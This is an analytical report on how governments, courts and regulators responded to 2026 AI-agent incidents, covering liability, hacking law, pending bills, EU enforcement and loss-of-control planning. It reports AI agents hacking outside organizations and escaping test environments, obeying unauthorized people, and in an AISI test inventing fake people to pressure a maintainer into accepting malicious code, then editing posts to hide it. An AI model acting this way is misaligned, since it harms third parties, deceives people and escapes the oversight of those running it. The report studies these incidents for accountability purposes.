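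*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using software designed to help organizations test their own defenses. They combined it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and at lower cost.

The best-known of these programs is ARTEX. Investigators or reporters have linked it to breaches at the CIA, the Treasury Department and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams. In one video, an FBI official said attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). The FBI didn't say how typical that was.

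As with DarkSide, the FBI named the tool before identifying the people who used it. Several groups had used ARTEX since at least August, and Microsoft had traced one of them to Cambodia. On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. It did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

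Some of the attackers may be spies. An FBI official told CyberScoop in September that the use of AI was growing fast, "whether it's nation-state or criminal." If spies and thieves download the same software, investigators can't tell from its traces which of them broke in.

The FBI took the lead on November 30 by launching Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help businesses, utilities and local governments defend themselves. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, with help from CISA and the National Security Agency, according to *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026). CISA had also responded to "numerous" AI-assisted attacks on federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies. Countershift builds on an earlier FBI campaign focused on Chinese threats, so the bureau could use much the same program against different suspects.

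The FBI gained a prominent role from this, but no new power over AI models. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) connects the campaign to a wider White House effort that followed attacks on military and government agencies. The victims again seem to have mattered more than the unidentified culprits.

### Identity checks or more policing?

If criminals are misusing AI models, a government could restrict who may use the models. Developers might have to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and limit the most dangerous abilities to people with a legitimate need. This would deter some criminals and give investigators a name to start from.

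Identity verification could also help defenders. Safeguards that block everyone can hinder a victim's own investigation, as they did at Hugging Face. The law firm Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) suggests that organizations may need trusted models on their own machines for such emergencies. A developer that had verified an investigator's identity in advance could instead let that person analyze malicious code.

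So far, the attacks of autumn 2026 have led to policing and advice rather than access rules. Countershift's section "Verify who gets access" is about attackers who pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers, not about the customers of AI companies. The December warning asked organizations to isolate compromised systems automatically and to have a human approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

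Identity checks would have limited effect on the methods the NCSC described. Developers can't check the identity of criminals who run an open model on their own computers. A reseller can pass the check and then sell access to people who couldn't, so developers would also have to look for signs of resale.

Withdrawing a tool may also come too late. ARTEX disappeared from the software site GitHub on October 8, about three months after its release. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Hacker News, cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and security testers. The takedown may have slowed ARTEX's spread, but it didn't stop it.

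Restricting frontier models would also miss a lot of ordinary crime. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to iDrop News' *FBI Says Cybercrime Cost Americans a Record $21 Billion in 2025*. The scams it describes involve faked documents, voices and videos, which many cheap tools can produce.

The government can also go after the businesses that criminals depend on, as it has with ransomware. In September 2021 the Treasury sanctioned SUEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, saying that more than 40% of its known transactions involved illicit actors. The government could target illegal resellers of AI access in the same way, without catching each of their customers. This precedent would be a poor reason to punish a mainstream developer, whose customers have mostly done nothing wrong.

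The identity checks that the US government proposed for cloud companies in 2024 covered only foreign customers, so they would not have identified an American gang. Requiring checks on everyone who uses a powerful model would probably take a new law, even if the police could prove that criminals were to blame.

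## If the developer was negligent, do courts or regulators take charge?

Courts make a careless developer pay after it has caused harm, while regulators tell it in advance what it must do. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, American lawmakers from both parties blamed the companies but disagreed about whether lawsuits, prosecutions or new rules should follow. By early December, Congress had passed none of their bills.

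### Three ways to make a developer careful

Suppose the developer of the shipping company's AI agent left out a safety check, and the agent deleted the port's booking records. In a negligence case, the port has to show that a reasonable developer would have included the check, and that leaving it out caused the loss. Under strict liability, the port only has to show that the agent caused the loss, however careful the developer was. A regulator could have required the check beforehand and fined the developer for leaving it out, even if no records had been lost.

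Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care is, which is hard when developers are still working out how to make agents safe. But developers also have to pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares lawsuits with regulation on four points:

- **Who knows more about the risk?** If the company does, liability works better, because the company can choose its own precautions. A poorly informed regulator might require the wrong ones.
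- **Can the company pay for the harm?** If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, because a company can't lose more than it has.
- **Is anyone likely to sue?** Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to bother.
- **Which costs less to run?** Courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while regulators have to check on everyone.

Shavell thought that knowledge and running costs generally favor liability, while the other two factors favor regulation. Since these factors often conflict, it may be best to use both liability and regulation.

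A hypothetical example shows why a developer's ability to pay matters. An AI company has $20 billion in assets, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A $500 million safeguard would remove the risk.

| | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected damage without the safeguard | 1% × $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Company's expected loss if victims always win | 1% × $20 billion | $200 million |
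| Company's expected loss if victims win half the time | 50% × 1% × $20 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | | $500 million |

Society would gain from the safeguard, which costs half as much as the damage it prevents on average. But the company would lose money on it, spending $500 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $200 million. Strict liability wouldn't change this, since the company still couldn't pay more than $20 billion. A regulator could require the safeguard. But if it required a different one that cost $2 billion and worked no better, society would spend twice as much as it saved.

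Liability could handle a much smaller accident like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could probably pay for the damage, and it admitted that its agents were responsible, so the victim knew whom to sue. Liability works less well when nobody connects the agents to the developer, as nearly happened at RubyGems, or when the damage is far greater.

### Letters, hearings and a voluntary promise

*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. The House cybersecurity committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on August 3, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026).

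In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He asked Altman for internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind the company's decisions by October 1, Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley also accused OpenAI of omitting important details from its public report and giving the outside reviewers too little access. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account.

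On September 30 Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue" agents. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. Hawley argued that AI agents are products and that if a recklessly made one crashes a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible."

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes most of the other Republicans on the panel as closer to President Trump, who wanted to hold back on regulation to compete with China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind. These senators cited a foreign threat to argue against controlling American developers, whereas in June officials had cited one to justify taking Fable 5 offline. Democrats on the panel wanted mandatory safety standards.

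The day before the hearing, Trump met AI executives at the White House, where several signed a commitment to use "layers of controls and audits." Trump called it "morally binding," which means nobody can enforce it directly. But if a company broke a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might have grounds to accuse it of deceiving consumers.

### Why the hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant did so knowingly or intentionally. The Justice Department says this includes showing that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

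According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face charges. But nobody at the company told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today."

At the September hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the hack. The result, Ohm said, would read like an indictment containing a confession. Ohm also acknowledged that hacking laws may be hard to apply, because lawmakers wrote the laws' intent requirements for humans.

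Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks prosecutors may have a way around the problem. The first company whose agents hacked an outsider could say it didn't know they would. Kajunju argues that after a second, third or fourth incident, a developer can't say that anymore, so another hack would be at least "knowing."

This argument works better for negligence than for the crime. A trucking company knows that some of its trucks will crash, but that doesn't make each crash intentional. Similarly, a developer can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that one is breaking into a particular company. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if staff saw an attack under way and let it continue. Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but that isn't the same as knowing about an attack on Hugging Face.

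Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to change the law instead. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, describes how their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA:

- An operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking, if it knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.
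- Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone at the developer wanted or expected a break-in. That would close the gap in the law, but it could also send someone to prison for carelessness. Bailey doubted that amending the act would help, because computer crime laws are supposed to apply to any technology.

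*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they had "announced" it.

### The same culprit, different remedies

On December 2, the House Oversight Committee heard from people who agreed that developers were responsible but disagreed about what to do. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports both sides.

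Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, urged Congress to "put our existing laws to work." He objected to the idea that AI systems had gone "rogue," because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. The law could require those people to take reasonable care and hold them responsible if they didn't. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, worried that the technology would look entirely different by the time Congress and regulators had spent two or three years on new rules.

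Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted "mandatory guardrails" instead of self-regulation. Developers would have to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators access. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies couldn't call their models too strong to control while leaving gaps in their own security.

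At the September hearing, Ohm praised the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, for adapting to new situations. But LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries or deaths linked to cyberattacks by agents, and a new right for victims to sue under the CFAA. The act already lets some victims sue, but they have to prove the same kind of violation that a prosecutor would.

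Existing law is available immediately, and it lets developers choose their own precautions. But the existing law Burlison cited was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Bailey wouldn't use. Courts can also be slow. Merck waited four and a half years after the NotPetya cyberattack for a trial judge to rule on its insurance claim. New rules could prevent harm instead of compensating for it, but only if regulators know which precautions work.

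The dispute also shows that people can agree on who is to blame and still disagree about which institution should take charge. Chilson and Plummer both blamed the developers, but Chilson concluded that courts and the FTC should act, while Plummer concluded that Congress should impose new rules.

### The lawsuit and the FTC investigation

On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack, asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit."

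Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

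OpenAI could still win the case without that defense, because LASST has to show that the company acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. OpenAI's early warnings about its agents could therefore be central to the case. OpenAI might also argue that LASST has no right to sue, since the agents hacked Hugging Face and not the nonprofit.

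The day after LASST sued, the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that the companies had recently disclosed hacks by their agents, but the FTC declined to give details. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) says the agency opened the investigation in the summer and could formally demand information.

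The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. It could gain more influence through a settlement. Its data security orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. A similar order could give the agency a lasting say in how a developer contains its agents.

State attorneys general can also use consumer law without waiting for an AI statute. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI over alleged harms from ChatGPT, though not over the hacks.

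### Whom the pending bills would empower

Some bills would give courts a larger role. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The grounds would include defective design and failure to warn (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), which could help victims who have no contract with the developer.

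The AI Kill Switch Act would empower a security agency, the Department of Homeland Security. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the department, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation. According to Ted Lieu's office, developers would also have to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights.

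Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill in response to the Hugging Face hack, which involved no foreign attacker. They still proposed giving control to security officials and consulting the head of the intelligence agencies. Lawmakers who blame an American company's model don't necessarily turn to judges or consumer regulators.

Other proposals would create technical standards and tests:

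- A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. In September the two pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would create security standards for companies, as Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports.
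- The SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, would require companies to publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose how they use AI to automate research and development. They would face civil penalties for violations.

At least one bill had been drafted before the hack became public. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, introduced it on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, and cited the hack when presenting it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This looks like another of Warnement's "prepackaged solutions."

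### Audits and fines in the states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that, for example, fails to report a serious incident or to follow its own published safety framework. In New York, the maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

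These fines would hardly affect the hypothetical company, which could save $500 million by leaving out the safeguard. They might be enough to make a developer file a report, but they are too small on their own to make it pay for an expensive safeguard.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audits could reduce one of the problems Shavell identifies with regulation, because officials would no longer have to rely entirely on a company's own account of its risks.

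### Europe's stronger powers

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the intrusions. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

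*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The regulator can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. If the invented company sold $30 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $900 million, more than the safeguard costs. The regulator can also fine a company for failing to assess a risk even if no accident happens, whereas a company facing only lawsuits can hope to be among the 99% that avoid one.

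The Commission's case is weakest on the AI Act's exemption for research, because the intrusions happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the act covers such failures. If it does not, the Commission may have no violation for which to impose the large fines available to it.

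### Who had real authority by December 2026

| Institution | Response to the intrusions | Power over developers in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House | Monitoring; voluntary commitments | The commitments added no legal power |
| Congress | Letters, hearings and bills | Can demand information; none of the bills had become law |
| FTC | Investigation | Can demand information and bring cases, as before |
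| California courts | LASST's lawsuit | Can order OpenAI to change its practices if LASST wins |
| States | No penalty announced over the Hugging Face hack | Fines in California; New York's and Illinois' laws start in 2027 |
| European Commission | Information requests; planned investigations | Can examine models and impose large fines |

The Commission and the states gained real authority in 2026, but probably not because of the intrusions. The EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024 and scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. California's law was already in force, and New York had passed its law before the agents attacked anyone. Illinois had probably passed its law by then too, since its legislators usually finish their session by the end of May. The intrusions gave these institutions a reason to use their powers, much as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown did for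 TSA.

Congress may do more in 2027. House Democrats promised to begin investigations in January, and Johnson describes a backlash against AI in the November elections. But by early December, even attacks on the federal government had not led to a new law. At the September hearing, Hawley listed the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the recent targets.

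The government had moved much faster against Fable 5, using export controls without a public finding that the model had caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, yet the White House's monitoring, the hearings and the FTC's investigation didn't take a model away from OpenAI. One reason may be that OpenAI had already deactivated the model that led the attack. But officials could have tried to use export controls on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

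## If an autonomous model is blamed, who takes responsibility?

Suppose investigators find that only the agent was at fault for deleting the port's booking records. No hacker tampered with it, the developer had tested it carefully, and the shipping company had only told it to clear a backlog. A court can't jail a model, but the port still wants compensation, and somebody has to stop the agent from deleting records again.

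Technical staff at the organizations that had been running the models did most of the work to stop and explain the AI incidents of summer 2026. They led mainly because they had the logs and knew how to read them. Leading this work didn't give them the power to decide who may release a model.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper. We usually blame people for what a machine does only if they had control over it and could have foreseen the result. An engineer who sets a factory robot's speed limit too high meets both conditions. A learning machine can reduce both control and foresight, because it develops behavior that the engineer didn't write and may not be able to predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept some harms for which it can't fairly blame anyone.

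Many of today's models don't keep learning once people are using them, but the argument still partly applies. Developers train a model on examples and rewards instead of writing its rules, so they can't find out what it will do by reading the code.

The usual reply is that designers and operators remain answerable. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people choose how to build these machines and who must answer for them. Operators can also foresee a type of error without foreseeing each instance. The shipping company couldn't have known that its agent would delete these particular records, but it could have known that an agent with permission to delete things would sometimes delete the wrong ones.

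This reply works well when someone gave an agent far more access than it needed, but less well against a careful developer, since almost any technology sometimes goes wrong. If knowing this were enough for blame, careful and reckless developers would be equally guilty. That would be strict liability, which may be a sensible way to compensate the port but is a poor basis for imprisoning anyone.

Responsibility is sometimes hard to assign because several people each had a little control. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week experiment in which 20 researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts and computers, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. Some obeyed people who had no authority over them. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret without checking that the secret was gone.

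If a stranger persuades an agent to do damage, the stranger gave the order, the owner granted the permissions, and the provider trained the model to be obliging, so each can blame the other two. The experiment is better evidence of divided control than of machine autonomy, because the agents rarely acted without human direction and their scheduling software often failed.

### Four gaps instead of one

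The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. The port case can illustrate each one.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | Nobody was careless |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part in what happened | The shipping company's staff can't say why the agent deleted the records |
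| Public accountability | Officials who can explain themselves to citizens | The port authority can't explain why it let the agent near its records |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and can do it | The developer and the shipping company each thought the other was checking permissions |

Different institutions could fill different gaps. A technical investigator can explain what happened, and a regulator can say in advance who must check the permissions. A court can make someone pay compensation even if nobody deserves punishment. If all of that happens, society may be able to live with the culpability gap, and inventing a culprit to fill it would be worse than leaving it open.

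### The nearest human

People sometimes blame someone who had little control over an automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

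In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators also faulted the driver, who had been looking at a phone, and criticized Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little to supervise its drivers.

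The safety driver was at fault, but the criminal case established only the driver's guilt, while the technical investigation also identified problems that Uber could fix. After an AI incident, the driver's equivalent might be the employee who was on call when an alert came in.

### Legal attempts to close the gap

Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defense and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

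California's ban on such defenses, which LASST is using against OpenAI, applies in civil cases. Developers can't argue that the AI did it, but they can still dispute causation, how much of the fault belongs to others, and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Arguing that nobody could have foreseen it is Matthias's argument in different words. In a negligence case, the ban may therefore affect the lawyers' arguments more than the outcome.

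Europe's new product liability directive goes further by removing the need to prove carelessness. It covers software, and its preamble says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation, though, so neither the port nor Hugging Face could use it.

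None of these laws helps a victim who can't find anyone to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person left to hold responsible.

One proposal borrows from maritime law. A court can arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay the victim if nobody contests the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would have only the parts of legal personhood that are useful for this. It could be liable without having a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

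The comparison with ships has two weaknesses. A ship's owner has a reason to appear in court because the ship is a single valuable object, whereas an agent may have no money and many copies, so nobody may have the same reason to appear for it. Personhood could also shield people who should be liable, because a company could give its riskiest work to an agent with no assets, which would then take the blame in the company's place. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring agents to carry insurance, though someone would have to enforce that requirement on agents without owners.

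Leibo and colleagues apply this part of their argument mainly to agents that have no owner or whose owner can't be identified. In most of the hacking incidents of summer 2026, the models' operators were known, so making the models liable would have added little and might have given the companies an excuse to avoid responsibility.

### A government tester with its own incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

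In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

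Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions that AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. About a fifth of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorized actions, compared with 8% of all runs. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often agents misbehave, even in tests like this one, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

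AISI's own choices helped cause the incident. To see what the models could do at their most capable, it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no system designed to monitor the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

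AISI designed the test, ran the agents, discovered the problem, investigated it and wrote the public account. This let staff trace the malicious code and stop every run within an hour of the first alert, which no outside agency could have done. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. But it has a reputation to protect, and it relies on the developers' goodwill for access to their models. It said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

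The government responded by giving AISI more to do. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that comprehensive monitoring and existing good practice, as advised by the National Cyber Security Centre, would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. So one government body had an incident that another's advice could probably have prevented. Narayan also said that AISI would supply evidence and expertise as the government considered stronger security rules for autonomous AI.

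Members of Parliament were more interested in who should have the final say. Three days before the minister's statement, the chair of the science committee had asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In October another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, questioned AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), says that "AISI is not a regulator." The committee wants the government, answering to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including weak rules on liability and no power to halt a model's deployment.

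The incident also nearly produced a moral crumple zone. If the maintainer had approved the code, the project's users would have seen him or her as a careless volunteer who let malware through. They might never have learned that the malware came from a government test, because nobody outside AISI had the agent's records.

### Who decides when control is lost

AISI could end its incident by switching off its own machines. If an AI system had spread to many companies' servers, no single operator could end the incident that way. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for emergencies in which regaining control would be extremely costly.

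The plan sorts emergencies by severity and by cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly or in too complex a way for people to keep up, as in a stock market flash crash. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher describes levels of authority but doesn't assign them to particular agencies, so the table lists the most likely decision-makers.

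| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class 0: measures within a single facility are enough | The operator, through automatic safeguards | The developer or operator |
| Class 1: officials must restrict some critical infrastructure | Regulators with emergency powers | National security officials, working with other countries |
| Class 2: officials must shut down critical infrastructure widely | Several governments, under a plan agreed in advance | The highest political leaders |

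For accidents, Gruetzemacher favors circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They work automatically, so the real power belongs to whoever sets the trigger beforehand, probably engineers and regulators. Against an adversary, someone has to authorize each step, and more damaging steps need approval from more senior people.

How people explain the emergency's cause would therefore strongly affect who takes charge. Calling it an accident favors technical staff and regulators, while calling it a rebellion favors security officials. But the plan doesn't cover how to detect a loss of control or verify what kind it is, so it starts after somebody has made that judgment. AISI's incident shows how hard the judgment can be. Even with full records of what the agents did, AISI couldn't say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

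A wrong guess could cause harm in either direction. An automatic safeguard that resets quickly might let a hostile system start again. Treating an accidental interaction between programs as hostile could keep hospitals or payment systems offline for much longer than necessary.

An earlier proposal depends less on who or what caused the incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes one federal AI emergency unit to prepare for a model that escapes control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who get around safeguards to make biological weapons. Inspectors working inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, would support the unit. It would coordinate departments and alert national security advisers, so it would inform decisions more than make them. The paper also recommends that the government settle which agency is responsible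 for what, which would leave less to argue about during a crisis.

Without such a plan, the US government would have to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, can help states deal with the consequences of an emergency, but it has no general power to make a company switch off a model. Cyber Command could probably act against copies of the model on foreign servers, though its 2018 power to act against four named countries wouldn't apply, because none of them would be behind the attack.

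At home, a 1934 law lets the president close wire communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the actions of a model that no country controls could count as a threat of war. As with IEEPA, officials who needed that power quickly would find it easier to justify if they suspected a foreign government.

Britain has started to prepare in a different way. Narayan announced that £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan would pay for two programs, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents. The use of defense money suggests that ministers see such incidents partly as a national security issue, even though they thought ordinary precautions would have prevented the ones so far. The funding doesn't put the military in charge, and the minister's statement came from the Cabinet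 Office.

### Does the word "rogue" favor technical experts?

If a model is blamed for acting on its own, technical experts are the obvious people to turn to. Much of the response to AISI's incident fits this pattern. AISI turned to METR, and the minister turned to AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Country News reported that OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to discuss safer testing.

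Descriptions of the incident can also hide what humans did. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the agents had carried out "unprompted" cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents to attack real people, but AISI had told them to solve a hacking challenge. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior." A genie grants a wish as worded, so the term draws attention to whoever made the wish.

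Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed in a way that partly supports the claim. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought talk of "going rogue" could obscure human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring and thought clearer civil liability might help. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, put more weight on the models themselves. Agents from several developers had behaved in similar ways, even though the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. If Hobbhahn is right, suing one careless tester won't fix the problem, and researchers need to find a different way to train models.

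In the United States, however, Senator Hawley, whose hearing had used the word, and Neil Chilson, who rejected it, both wanted to hold people legally responsible.

There are simpler reasons why experts led the response to AISI's incident. AISI found no real-world harm, so nobody had much to sue over. Only people with access to the logs and the skill to read them could explain what had happened. They would have been just as needed if everyone had blamed a careless engineer, and a court hearing a negligence case would call many of them as witnesses.

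An incident that killed people would be a much better test of the label officials give an agent. Bereaved families would probably sue the company regardless of the label. Technical experts would still have to explain the agent's behavior, but a judge or jury would decide whether the company had to pay.

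## Who gains while attribution is slow or disputed?

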